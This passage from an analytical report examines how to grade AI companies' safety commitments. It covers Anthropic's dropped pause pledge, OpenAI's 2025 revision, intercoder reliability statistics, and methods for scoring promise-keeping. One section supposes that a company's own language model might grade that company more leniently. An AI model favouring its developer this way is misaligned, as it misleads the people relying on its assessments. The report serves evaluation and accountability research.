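Outsiders still had little notice, because the public learned of the new policy on the day it took effect. According to Thomas, staff could read early discussion of a similar policy in January 2025 and had seen drafts close to the final text for at least three months. People deciding in late 2025 whether to work for Anthropic may therefore have relied on a promise that the company was already preparing to remove.

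Critics can also point to the timing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies, wrote that as far as he could recall, they had almost always gone back on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". On 10 November 2026, less than nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The old policy had a similar threshold, and Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to meet its security requirements in time without pausing or drastically slowing development.

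Anthropic has since changed the wording of the threshold, so nobody can be sure that the old duty would have applied in November. Anthropic also didn't hide its expectations, since Karnofsky wrote in February that its leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. But the short gap suggests that the commitment mattered and that removing it was a substantive change.

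### Questions on which fair judges could differ

**Control.** Anthropic can't decide how fast OpenAI or Google works, or whether Congress passes a law. But it helps set the pace of the race it cites as a reason for changing its commitment. In thezvi's view, Anthropic's models were very clearly at the frontier by the time of the change. I.M.J. McInnis, another critic whom thezvi quotes, argued that political will also depends partly on what AI developers tell the public, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had often dismissed the idea of a pause. Williams and Freund make a milder version of this point. They think a company that blames a lack of regulation should push harder for regulation, and that Anthropic has done less than its own argument calls for.

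A fair judge could reply that one company has little influence on American politics, and that Anthropic's rivals would probably have kept going whatever it said. But Anthropic had more control over the design flaws, because it wrote the policy itself.

**Purpose.** The central disagreement is whether the change in circumstances defeated the commitment's purpose, which was to keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. If that is right, the change did defeat the purpose, because keeping the commitment could have made the world less safe.

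By contrast, Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and might have prompted others to act. They also think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Karnofsky expects that, in the current climate, a pause would instead make the company look alarmist and make it easier for its rivals to raise money and recruit staff. Nobody has tried a pause at this scale, so there isn't much evidence for either prediction.

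The argument that Anthropic could not meet the requirements is weaker. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND found that its highest standard for protecting model weights, Security Level 5, is "currently not possible". But the standard Anthropic moved from its commitments to its recommendations was Level 4. More importantly, Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards, and pausing was possible, though it would have been very expensive.

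Even if a judge accepts Anthropic's argument about purpose, it is only a good reason to withdraw the promise and doesn't show that Anthropic should have made it. Habryka, for instance, thinks Anthropic should never have published the policy and was right to abandon it, but should still answer for both publishing and abandoning it.

In return, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some that it uses only internally. It said that independent experts would review the reports in certain circumstances. It also promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if it could do so at a similar cost.

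Williams and Freund were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive, largely because of the reports and the roadmap. They note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Habryka is more critical. He thinks Anthropic should now say it "intends" to do things, because its defence of the change shows that it no longer treats such statements as commitments. For grading purposes that goes too far, because a grader can check whether a Risk Report appeared on time whatever Anthropic calls the promise.

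Some evidence suggests that Anthropic has followed through. On 2 April, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its roadmap goals, including launching research projects on new forms of security. Launching a project is an easy goal to meet, but Anthropic replaced it with more detailed ones. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. The policy is still changing quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

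None of this does much for the people who relied most on the old promise. Thomas accepts that the policy helped recruit staff who were worried about AI safety, though he thinks other assurances mattered more. If a researcher turned down another job because of the commitment to pause, a Risk Report doesn't undo that decision. But a company can hardly compensate everyone who believed its promise, and a fair judge might accept an honest explanation and better reporting as a reasonable substitute.

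### OpenAI's revision in April 2025

OpenAI weakened its framework ten months before Anthropic released version 3. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI promised to deploy only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In April 2025 it added its clause on rivals. The coder should mark the original promise as withdrawn in April 2025 and start a new entry for the conditional promise from the same date.

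Some answers are the same for both companies. OpenAI published its change before using it, and it could easily have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors. It doesn't control its rivals' releases, though its own releases also put pressure on those rivals.

The companies had different purposes and offered different things in return. OpenAI's clause requires, among other conditions, a public announcement and no meaningful increase in overall risk. These conditions are much closer to Anthropic's October 2024 exception than to version 3. OpenAI also left in place its promise to halt development at the Critical threshold, which Astra reached in 2026.

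OpenAI therefore gave up less in April 2025 than Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic explained its change more fully and introduced Risk Reports, while OpenAI's revision added nothing comparable. The Future of Life Institute accurately counted both companies among the four that had weakened or dropped pledges to pause, but readers need the second column to see how much the two changes differed.

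## Checking that different coders reach the same result

If two people apply the same written rules to the same company and get different grades, readers can't tell whether a bad grade reflects the company or the person who assigned it. Evaluators can check for this by having coders grade the same company separately and comparing their results. Intercoder reliability is the degree to which those results match.

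### Three decisions to test

Coders decide whether a statement is a commitment, whether its trigger has occurred, and whether the company kept the commitment. Evaluators should test agreement on each decision separately, because a single agreement figure for the final grades doesn't show which decisions coders disagreed on.

For example, one coder might decide that OpenAI's duty to halt Astra's development was triggered on 7 August, and another that it was triggered on 1 September. They could then give OpenAI different grades even if they agreed on everything it did. A rule for deciding when a duty is triggered would help them, but clearer grading rules wouldn't.

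Disagreements at each step also add up. Suppose that, of every 100 statements at least one of two coders lists as a commitment, both list 74. They agree about the trigger for 90% of those 74, and where they agree about the trigger, they agree about the grade 93% of the time. They therefore reach the same result for only 62 of the 100 statements. Reporting only the 93% would make the process look much more reliable than it is.

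### What pledge researchers found

Thomson and colleagues tested the first and last of these decisions. For the first, nine researchers separately looked for pledges in part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto, the text that Müller later gave to online workers. The nine found 99 pledges between them. The reliability for each pair of researchers was:

x / n

Here x is the number of statements that both members of the pair identified as pledges, and n is the number that at least one of the nine identified, which was 99. The average was 74%, so a typical pair had about 73 pledges in common.

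This formula is strict. Two researchers who picked exactly the same 80 statements would have scored only 81%, because others found 19 more. The formula sensibly leaves out every statement that all nine rejected. A manifesto has many sentences that nobody would call a pledge, and agreement about those would inflate the figure.

Separate tests within countries gave higher figures, from 80% in Ireland to 94% in Sweden. Part of the difference may be due to coders knowing the country well or working in smaller groups. Even so, an evaluator of AI companies should expect a noticeable share of the list to depend on who compiled it, and should have at least two people compile it separately.

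To test agreement on grading, the researchers randomly chose 40 pledges, five from each of eight countries. Seven researchers graded each pledge, and the average agreement across the 21 possible pairs of researchers was 93%.

But the researcher responsible for each country gave the others the evidence he or she had used, translated where necessary and without revealing the grade, so they did not look for evidence themselves. The test therefore shows that people who read the same documents usually reach the same grade, but it does not measure disagreement over which documents to look for. The researcher who chose the documents had already graded the pledge, and may have favoured documents that supported that grade.

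This gap matters more for AI companies because much of the evidence about them is scattered or hard to find. An evaluator should therefore test the grading twice on a sample of commitments, once with a shared file of evidence and once with each coder searching alone. If coders agree 93% of the time with the shared file and 75% when searching alone, the evaluator needs to improve the search instructions more than the grading rules.

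Thomson and colleagues don't report a test for triggers, which matter much less for election pledges. An evaluator could give coders the text of each conditional commitment and the evidence about its trigger. Each coder would answer "occurred", "has not occurred" or "cannot tell", and give a date if it occurred.

Small tests give only rough figures. If two coders agree on 36 of 40 commitments, or 90%, their true agreement rate could plausibly be from about 77% to 96%. Most AI companies have few enough commitments for two people to code all of them.

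### Three measures of agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which coders gave the same answer. It is easy to understand, but it overstates how reliable the coding is when one answer is very common. Two coders who each wrote "kept" for a random 90% of commitments and "not kept" for the rest, without reading any of them, would still agree about 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

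κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the proportion of items on which the coders agreed. Pe is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two coders' rates for each possible answer and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between coders about the same item, and De is the average disagreement if all their answers were paired at random. Alpha works with any number of coders, even if some skipped items. *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* (2022), which describes a collection of fact-checked Czech claims, used alpha for both reasons.

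Alpha can also account for how far apart two grades are. *Increasing Coverage and Precision of Textual Information in Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2023) points out that the standard version of kappa can't, so on a scale from 1 to 5, it counts grades of 1 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as grades of 4 and 5.

Suppose two coders grade 20 commitments and agree on 16 (eight kept, four partly kept and four not kept). On the other four, one coder writes "kept" and the other gives a lower grade, and each coder is stricter twice. In the table, "kept" counts as 2, "partly kept" as 1 and "not kept" as 0, and alpha uses the squared difference between grades.

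| The four disagreements | Percentage agreement | Kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kept" against "partly kept" | 80% | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| "Kept" against "not kept" | 80% | 0.68 | 0.49 |

Only alpha shows that the second pair of coders has a much bigger problem. Labels such as "not triggered" and "cannot be verified" don't fit on this scale, so evaluators should calculate agreement on them separately, treating every disagreement as equally serious.

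In 1977, Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". Klaus Krippendorff recommended relying on data only if alpha is at least 0.80, and drawing only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

These thresholds are conventions, and the same number can look much better under one guide than another. In *Multi-Task Learning for Features Extraction in Financial Annual Reports* (2024), 13 people labelled sentences from company reports. Their kappa on one task was "moderate" under one guide, but under another it implied that less than a third of the labels were reliable.

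Fact-checking studies often accept fairly low agreement between coders. *Assisting the Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports 0.42 for verdicts, using a version of kappa for more than two coders, and *CsFEVER and CTKFacts* calls an alpha of 0.56 adequate for such a complex task. An evaluator who publicly accuses companies of breaking their commitments should aim for 0.80.

Rare grades need particular care because coders can agree on most commitments and still disagree about which ones get the rare grade. Suppose two coders each mark five of 100 commitments "not kept", but only two of those commitments are the same. They agree on 94% of the commitments, but most of their "not kept" grades don't match, and kappa is only 0.37. The same effect appears in *Same question, different history* (2026), in which two language models coded about 62,000 answers. The models agreed on 97% of the answers, but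 kappa was 0.60 because only about 5% of the answers were in the category of interest.

An average agreement score can also hide one coder who often disagrees with the others. In *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a study of arguments in Switzerland's national languages, alpha for one task ranged from 0.23 to 0.86 depending on the pair of coders, and one Italian coder had low agreement with everyone else. Evaluators with more than two coders should therefore publish the agreement score for every pair.

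### The White House scores

The two coders who applied Wang and colleagues' yes-or-no indicators agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%, which the paper calls "substantial agreement". It does not report kappa, but a reader can estimate it:

- Observed agreement: 363 / 480 = 0.756
- Chance agreement, if both coders said yes 53.3% of the time: 0.533² + 0.467² = 0.502
- Kappa: (0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) = 0.51

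A kappa of 0.51 usually counts as moderate. The calculation uses the average of the final scores, 53.3%, because the paper's text doesn't give the two coders' separate rates. The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption, since when two coders answer only yes or no and agree 75.6% of the time, kappa can't be higher than about 0.54, whatever their rates. If both coders had said yes 70% of the time, kappa would be 0.42.

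The whole team then settled the remaining 117 scores, or about seven of each company's 30. Anthropic finished one indicator ahead of Google, so a different decision on a single disputed score could have produced a tie.

The final scores are probably more reliable than either coder's first attempt, because more people considered the difficult cases. But the 75.6% doesn't measure the final scores' reliability. Measuring that would require a second team to score the same companies and settle its own disagreements.

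Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on the commitments' ambiguous wording and on how much the companies' documentation varied in detail. They developed specific criteria for each indicator as disagreements came up. That was a reasonable way to start with such vague commitments, but the companies' records could have influenced the criteria used to judge them. The next team can avoid this by starting from the published criteria.

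### Bias that agreement cannot reveal

Two coders who share a view of a company can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose two companies each publish ten reports three weeks late. Both coders like the first company and grade its reports "kept", but they apply the rules properly to the second and grade its reports "partly kept". Their kappa is 1, although they graded the same conduct differently. *From Agreement to Epistemic Alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that kappa summarises whether judgements match without modelling how people reached them.

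Experiments on voters suggest that this kind of bias is a real risk. Bonilla (2025), in *The Influence of Partisanship on Assessments of Promise Fulfillment and Accountability*, analysed answers from 237 Democrats and 140 Republicans in the United States. Each read about an invented politician, from their own party or the other one, who had promised to fight for or against a border wall. They then read that the politician had kept, partly kept or broken the promise.

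Bonilla asked people how successful the politician had been on the issue and whether he had acted to keep his promise, and combined the answers into one rating. People rated politicians from the other party lower in all three situations, but the gap was smallest for broken promises.

They did take some account of the facts. They rated their own party's politicians higher for a partly kept promise than for a broken one, and higher still for a fully kept one. They also rated the other party's politicians higher for a partly kept promise than for a broken one, but a fully kept promise did not clearly raise the rating further.

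Bonilla asked people whether they liked the politician and would vote for someone similar. When the politician was from the other party, their answers did not detectably depend on whether the politician had kept the promise. This is a good reason to ask coders narrow questions about what a company did, and never for an overall impression.

The experiment used voters recruited online, who had no coding rules. Trained coders with a written definition of "partly kept" should do better, though the experiment can't show by how much. AI companies also don't divide people as neatly as American parties do, but many people who know enough to grade these companies have worked for, applied to, invested in or campaigned against one.

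### Reducing bias

The most direct remedy is to hide the company's name. Someone who won't be grading can replace the names of companies, products and executives in the evidence file with neutral labels. This works well for routine commitments, such as publishing a report with each new model, but badly for famous ones, since almost anyone in the field would recognise a promise of 20% of a company's computing power. After grading each commitment, coders should guess which company made it, so that the evaluator can check whether they were harsher or more lenient when they guessed correctly.

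An evaluator can also test coders for bias before the real grading starts by adapting Bonilla's design. The evaluator invents cases and randomly attaches a real company's name to each, so that different coders see the same case under different names. If coders forgive a late report from Anthropic but not an identical one from Meta, the company's name is probably affecting their grades. With only a few coders, this test would detect only a large bias.

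Choosing coders with opposed views also helps. If someone who admires a company and someone who campaigns against it both conclude that it broke a commitment, the company will find that result hard to dismiss. They will probably disagree more often than two like-minded coders, so kappa may fall. A kappa of 0.7 from coders with opposed views can still be better evidence of fairness than 0.9 from two supporters of the company. Evaluators should publish each coder's relevant jobs, investments and campaigning so that readers can judge how different the coders were.

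The team should settle its rules before it grades the companies. It can practise on a small set of commitments, discuss the disagreements and revise the rules. It should then calculate the reliability figure only from the remaining commitments, using the grades coders gave before discussing them. If the team later finds a serious flaw in a rule, it should change the rule for every company and report the change.

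Finally, for each disputed commitment, the team should publish both coders' first scores, their reasons and the final decision. Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for each of their 480 final scores, which lets outsiders challenge individual decisions. Publishing the first scores as well would let readers see how each company would have scored if either coder had worked alone.

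### Language models as coders

Language models can read far more documents than people can, and they are cheap enough to use on every commitment, but pledge researchers have been sceptical of automated coding. In *An Agenda for Comparative Research on Electoral Pledges*, Naurin, Thomson and colleagues accept that automated methods are more reliable than human coders, but conclude that attempts to detect pledges by machine "have largely failed" because the work needs human judgement and an understanding of context. A program can be reliable and still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake every time. An evaluator therefore has to compare a model's answers with those of careful human coders, not only with its own earlier answers.

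Researchers have since tried automated methods on several parts of the job, with different measures of success.

| Work | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SemEval-2025 Task 6 | Finds companies' promises and supporting evidence | Best English scores from 0.58 to 0.82, depending on the task |
| PledgeTracker | Finds events that show progress on election pledges | 76% of selected events useful; 55% of useful events selected |
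| *Commitment Checklist* | Decides whether researchers made promised changes to their papers | Models accepted 74–78% of people's answers; other people accepted 73% |

*SemEval-2025 Task 6* (Chen, Seki and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on companies' environmental, social and governance reports in five languages. The systems judged whether a passage contained a promise, whether it gave evidence that the company was acting on it, how clearly the evidence supported the promise, and when someone should check the promise. On the English reports, the best scores (out of 1) were 0.82 for finding promises, 0.79 for evidence, 0.67 for clarity and 0.58 for timing. The human annotators had also agreed less about clarity and timing, so the questions themselves were probably part of the difficulty.

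None of the competition's four tasks involved checking whether the company had kept its promise. The competition also defined a promise much more broadly than pledge research does, so a statement of principle about diversity could count. Annotators found a promise in 755 of the 1,000 English passages. A system trained on these labels would probably include many of an AI company's vague assurances in the list of commitments to be scored.

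*PledgeTracker* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) helps with a later step, the search for evidence. It was developed with Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. The system searches the web for articles about a pledge, generates questions from what it finds, and uses them to search again. A language model then extracts dated events from the articles and selects those that show progress or a lack of it. The system puts these events in a timeline with links to the sources, but a person still has to decide the grade.

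Between June and September 2025, two fact-checkers used PledgeTracker to follow 68 of the Labour Party's pledges. They judged 152 of 513 events useful. PledgeTracker had selected 110 events, of which 84 were useful, so it missed 68 useful ones. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages in the table, was 0.641. It may have missed more, because the test covered only events that it had already extracted from its search results.

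In a smaller comparison, PledgeTracker found 68% of the useful web pages that any of three tools found, while an ordinary Google search found 15%. It also alerted the fact-checkers to a High Court ruling on private school fees that had received little coverage. However, the system sometimes described events in ways that its sources didn't support, and the two fact-checkers who judged it were co-authors of the paper. A similar tool could help evaluators of AI companies find evidence, but an empty timeline wouldn't prove that a company did nothing.

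Chen and Gurevych (2026), in *Commitment Checklist*, used language models to check whether researchers had kept their promises to conference reviewers, such as adding an experiment or releasing their code. The models extracted about 89,000 promises from two conferences and compared each one with the final paper. They classified about 76% of the promises at one conference and 73% at the other as kept.

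To check the method, Chen and Gurevych had people judge 600 of the promises, then measured how often other people and three language models accepted those judgements as correct. People accepted 72.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 75.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78% and GPT-5 74.1%. The models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. This is encouraging for the models, but it also shows that people often disagreed.

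Chen and Gurevych argue that accuracy of around 75% is enough to spare most authors false alarms. That may be acceptable for private reminders to authors, but not for public accusations. Suppose companies have kept 300 of 400 commitments, and a model misjudges a quarter of the kept ones and a quarter of the broken ones. It will report 150 commitments as broken, half of them falsely. Chen and Gurevych want authors to be able to reply that a promise no longer applies or that the model may be mistaken.

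Checking a promise against one finished paper is also easier than grading an AI company, whose conduct may leave no public record. *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026) describes a system for a harder case, which labels Greek politicians' promises as fulfilled, deferred or contradicted. "Deferred" covers laws that leave the details to later decrees, which the government may never issue. Evaluators of AI companies would need a model that can also apply labels such as "not triggered" and "cannot be verified".

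Models have improved a great deal since most of these tests, so current ones would probably score higher. For now, an evaluator can reasonably use a model as an additional coder. The model would get the same rules and evidence as the human coders, and the evaluator would calculate how often it agrees with them, separately for identifying commitments, triggers and grades. People should check every "not kept" grade and a random sample of the other results. The evaluator should publish the model's exact version and the instructions it was given.

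### When a company's own model grades the company

The strongest language models come from the companies whose commitments need grading. If Claude grades Anthropic, or a GPT model grades OpenAI, the company has trained its own grader. This could bias the grades even if nobody intended favouritism, because the company chooses the text its model is trained on, which may include its own account of its safety work.

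In *Same question, different history*, neither of the two coding models supplied the final code for its own answers, in case it favored them. Evaluators would have to test separately whether models are also too lenient toward the companies that made them.

An evaluator can check whether AI models favour their own developers by giving the same files to models from several companies. Suppose Claude marks 80% of Anthropic's commitments as kept and the other models mark 70%, while all of them mark about 60% of OpenAI's as kept. Claude is then grading Anthropic, but not OpenAI, more leniently than the other models do, and the evaluator should exclude its grades for Anthropic. Hiding the companies' names may help less with models than with people, because a model may recognise a well-known commitment from its wording.

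A rival's model isn't neutral either, since OpenAI and Google both compete with Anthropic. A model with public weights from a developer outside the comparison avoids the most obvious conflicts, and the evaluator can keep a copy so that others can repeat the work. But even models from unconnected companies may share a bias, because they are trained on much of the same text, including newspapers that report broken promises far more often than kept ones. Agreement among three models that a company broke a commitment is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who searched for the evidence separately.

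## Turning grades into a fair comparison of companies

Once every commitment has a grade or label, readers will want one number for each company. An evaluator can calculate that number in several reasonable ways, and the choice can change how the companies rank.

Take two invented companies. Company A has made 40 commitments and Company B has made ten.

| Grade or label | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
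| Kept | 14 | 7 |
| Partly kept | 4 | 1 |
| Not kept | 3 | 0 |
| Cannot be verified | 5 | 1 |
| Not triggered | 8 | 1 |
| Not yet due | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 10 |

A catalogue of inconsistencies would list three failures for A and none for B, but it would omit that A kept twice as many commitments as B.

### Choosing the denominator

The share of commitments a company kept should count only those it has had to act on so far. For A, that excludes the six not yet due and the eight not triggered, which leaves 26. For B, it leaves nine.

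| Measure | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 14 of 26 (54%) | 7 of 9 (78%) |
| At least partly kept | 18 of 26 (69%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| At least partly kept, if the company kept every commitment that cannot be verified | 23 of 26 (88%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |

B does better on all three measures, so the catalogue ranked the companies correctly, at least by this standard, but it greatly exaggerated the difference between them.

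Other denominators change the gap a lot. If the evaluator counted untriggered commitments as kept, A's share would rise to 22 of 34 (65%) and B's to eight of ten (80%). B's lead would shrink from 24 percentage points to 15, although neither company had done anything differently. Dividing the number kept by all commitments would have the opposite effect. A's share would fall to 35%, mainly because it has made many promises about events that haven't happened yet.

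B's score also depends on only nine commitments, so one changed grade can move it by 11 points, compared with four for A. If a second team of coders decided that B had only partly kept two of the seven commitments in the top row, B's score would drop to 56% and its lead would almost disappear. Coders often disagree about more than two grades, so a ranking based on nine commitments is not very reliable.

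### Reporting a range when evidence is missing

Five of A's commitments and one of B's cannot be verified. Counting all of these as not kept gives each company's lowest possible score, and counting them all as kept gives its highest. A therefore kept between 54% and 73% of its commitments in full, and B between 78% and 89%. The ranges don't overlap, so B kept the larger share whatever the missing evidence would show.

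That can easily change. If the evidence for one more of B's kept commitments proved too weak, B's range would be 67% to 89%, which overlaps with A's. The evaluator should then report that the evidence doesn't show which company kept the larger share.

A simpler method leaves out the commitments that outsiders can't verify, which gives A 67% and B 88%. This assumes that companies keep those commitments as often as the ones outsiders can verify, and a study of climate targets gives good reason to doubt that.

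### The climate targets that disappeared

*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) covers 1,041 firms that had set targets to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020 and had reported those targets to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data from companies. By 2021, 633 had met their target and 88 had reported falling short. The other 320 had stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the outcome, and the researchers call these targets "disappeared".

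| Treatment of the 320 disappeared targets | Share of targets met |
|---|---|
| Count them all as missed | 61% |
| Leave them out | 88% |
| Count them all as met | 92% |

Many of these firms still disclosed their emissions, so the researchers could partly check what had happened. Among disappeared firms with an absolute target (a cut in total emissions, rather than in emissions per unit of output), 63.2% would have missed it, compared with 12% of the firms that reported an outcome. If the 63.2% held for all 320 disappeared firms, about 72% of the targets would have been met overall, far less than the 88% calculated without those firms.

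The comparison with AI is imperfect because the climate firms stopped reporting a figure, which is more suspicious than never having published who can access a model's weights. But the study shows that assuming missing results resemble the published ones can be badly wrong, and using a range avoids that assumption.

The researchers think some firms whose targets disappeared had quietly dropped a target they expected to miss, while others had replaced theirs with a more ambitious one. On average, these firms cut their emissions by about as much as the firms that met their targets, although they were more likely to have been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic can't explain most of the cases, because only 15% of these firms dropped out in 2020.

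Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) describes how Finnair replaced one climate target with others. In 2017, the airline announced that it would lower the carbon intensity of its emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention that target. Finnair had instead set targets to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and reach net zero by 2045. The new targets may well be better for the climate, but they don't show whether Finnair met the old one.

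### Counting withdrawn commitments

AI companies can also delete commitments. Suppose A deletes two of the six that are not yet due. A's score stays at 54% if the evaluator drops them from the count, but falls to 14 of 28, or 50%, if the evaluator counts them as not kept.

Leaving deleted promises out of the score rewards companies for quietly deleting them. If Company A expects to miss two deadlines, it can avoid losing four points by removing those promises first. If it expected to miss all six, deleting them would keep its score from falling to 44%.

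Counting withdrawn promises as not kept would be unfair in a different way, because a company can have a good reason to withdraw a promise. It would also discourage honesty. If openly withdrawing a promise lowered a company's score as much as breaking it, the company might as well leave the promise on its website and hope that nobody checks. Williams and Freund defended Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to pause by arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

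It is better to show withdrawals separately and give the score both with and without them. Company A's result would then read "54% kept, two commitments withdrawn; 50% if these count as not kept". The evaluator should also say whether the company announced each withdrawal or outsiders discovered it.

This requires someone to watch for changes. CDP asks firms every year whether they have an emissions target, so the researchers could see which targets had disappeared. There is no equivalent survey of AI companies, though according to Gallagher, the Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard tracks changes to safety policies as well as violations.

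### Weighting commitments by importance

So far every commitment has counted equally, whether it concerned an annual report or stopping development of a dangerous model. Most readers would care much more about the second.

The same problem arises with election pledges. Mellon (2021), in *Which Promises Actually Matter?*, used a survey experiment to estimate how central voters thought each promise was to the British Conservatives' 2017 manifesto. Weighting the promises by these estimates lowered the party's score by 21 percentage points. Promises about the European Union counted seven times as much as before, promises about immigration six times as much, and miscellaneous administrative promises less than half as much.

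The Conservatives fulfilled 175 of 257 promises, or 68%, in the unweighted count. That count gave equal weight to continuing to support a Welsh-language television channel, which they did, and to leaving the EU and bringing net migration below 100,000, which they did not. The New World's *Tories failed on half their 2017 manifesto pledges, researchers find* reported all these examples. It also reported that the party had fulfilled "only 48%" of its promises, apparently the weighted score, and then quoted one of the researchers giving the raw count. A reader could easily conclude that the Conservatives had broken 134 promises, when the true number was 82. An evaluator who publishes a weighted score should always print the unweighted one beside it.

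Weights also depend on whose view of importance the evaluator uses. In *Weighting Pledge Fulfilment*, Dufresne, Fortier-Chouinard and colleagues tried four measures of importance on the Canadian Liberals' 2021 pledges: attention in parliamentary speeches, attention in the news, attention in lobbyists' requests, and public opinion surveys. The first three tended to agree with each other but not with public opinion. The party's score was again lower when all four were combined.

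AI companies don't have voters, so it is even less clear whose priorities should count. Someone worried about engineered pandemics would probably give the most weight to safeguards against biological weapons, while a parent might put protecting children first.

The size of the weights also matters. Suppose six of A's 26 commitments concern severe risks, and A kept five and broke one. Suppose also that three of B's nine do, and that B kept one and partly kept another, while the third cannot be verified.

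| Weight of a severe-risk commitment | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | 54% | 78% |
| Double | 59% | 67% |
| Triple | 63% | 60% |

B still leads with double weight, but A overtakes it with triple weight. Neither weight is obviously correct, and an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the grades could choose the winner.

For that reason, the main score should probably be unweighted. The evaluator can mark the most important commitments before grading starts, ideally after consulting several groups with different priorities, and report those results separately. Readers would then see that A kept five of six commitments on severe risks and B kept one of three, which is more informative than either weighted percentage.

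### Allowing for easy promises

A company can also get a high score by promising only what is easy. The easiest promise is to carry on as before. Governing parties at least partly fulfilled 89% of their pledges to keep the status quo, against 56% of their other pledges. Thomson and colleagues left the status quo pledges out of their main statistical analysis because they considered them qualitatively different from pledges to change something. The fulfillment rate for status quo pledges also varied little between types of government, so they are of little use for judging which governments are better at keeping their promises.

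Suppose five of B's nine commitments were to continue what it was already doing, and B kept all five. That means it kept only two of the four that required a change. If A made two commitments to continue what it was already doing and kept both, it kept 12 of its other 24. Both companies then kept half of their commitments to do something new, so B's whole lead came from easier promises.

Promises to continue a practice can still be valuable. Anthropic's promise to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons takes no new work at first, but it could become harder to keep if rivals dropped theirs. Evaluators should therefore mark such promises and show the score with and without them, as Thomson and colleagues did, rather than leave them out.

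Someone who knows that a company broke a promise will tend to think the promise was hard to keep, so anyone rating difficulty should do it before seeing the grades. Difficulty may also explain broken promises less well than people expect. Jiang and colleagues found no association between how ambitious a firm's climate target was and whether the firm missed it.

Political parties don't necessarily promise less when they expect obstacles. Thomson and colleagues point out that small parties, which rarely govern alone, don't write more modest programmes than large ones. A party can have good reasons to promise what it probably can't deliver, such as gaining room to negotiate with a coalition partner or showing commitment to its supporters. AI companies have no coalition partners, so they may have more reason to make modest promises.

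The best way to allow for difficulty is to compare two companies on promises they both made. Suppose six of B's nine commitments come from a text that A also signed. If A kept five of those six and B kept four, A did better on identical promises, even though B has the higher overall score. This method works well for the White House and Seoul commitments, which many companies signed, but it can't be used for most promises in companies' own safety frameworks.

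### Whether the company would have acted anyway

Even a difficult commitment may have changed nothing if the company had already planned to do what it promised. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when the company makes no changes. They recommend progress reports, partly to show whether companies acted differently because of their commitments.

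Companies rarely provide such evidence, but some exists for Anthropic's safety framework. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky wrote that without something like the framework, Anthropic's models would be less resistant to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. He said this protection required work from many departments with other priorities, and a publicly declared goal helped coordinate them. When staff considered changing the safeguards, they often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next public report.

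Karnofsky helped run the policy, so he may overestimate its effect. Even so, he was unsure whether the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort, and he worried that the policy's focus on stopping the theft of model weights had drawn attention away from less glamorous security work. A commitment can therefore change what a company does without clearly making it safer.

None of this should affect the grade. Outsiders usually can't know what a company would have done without the promise, and the company's motives don't change whether it kept its word. The evaluator can record in a note any evidence of whether the promise made a difference, such as a safeguard that existed before the promise or one that only companies making the promise adopted.

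### How scores change what companies promise

Companies will respond to whatever an evaluator publishes. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, has warned that a "wall of shame" discourages companies from making substantial commitments that people can check. He thinks a company that makes real commitments and breaks some of them tends to be better than one that makes none.

If Company A had never made the three promises it broke, a catalogue of its broken promises would be empty, and its share of kept commitments would rise from 54% to 61%. A percentage is fairer than a catalogue, but a company can still raise it by promising less, so the number of commitments should always appear beside the percentage.

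Karnofsky's account suggests this worry is realistic. He wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version of Anthropic's policy if he had expected people to treat later changes as dishonourable. He works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in gentler criticism of it, but staff at other companies have presumably drawn the same lesson.

The climate study shows what can happen when nobody tracks whether firms keep their promises. After firms announced their 2020 targets, they received more favourable media coverage and better environmental ratings. Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty, on average, for the firms that missed their targets. Firms that set targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records, which would make sense if some had noticed that they could make empty promises without being penalised.

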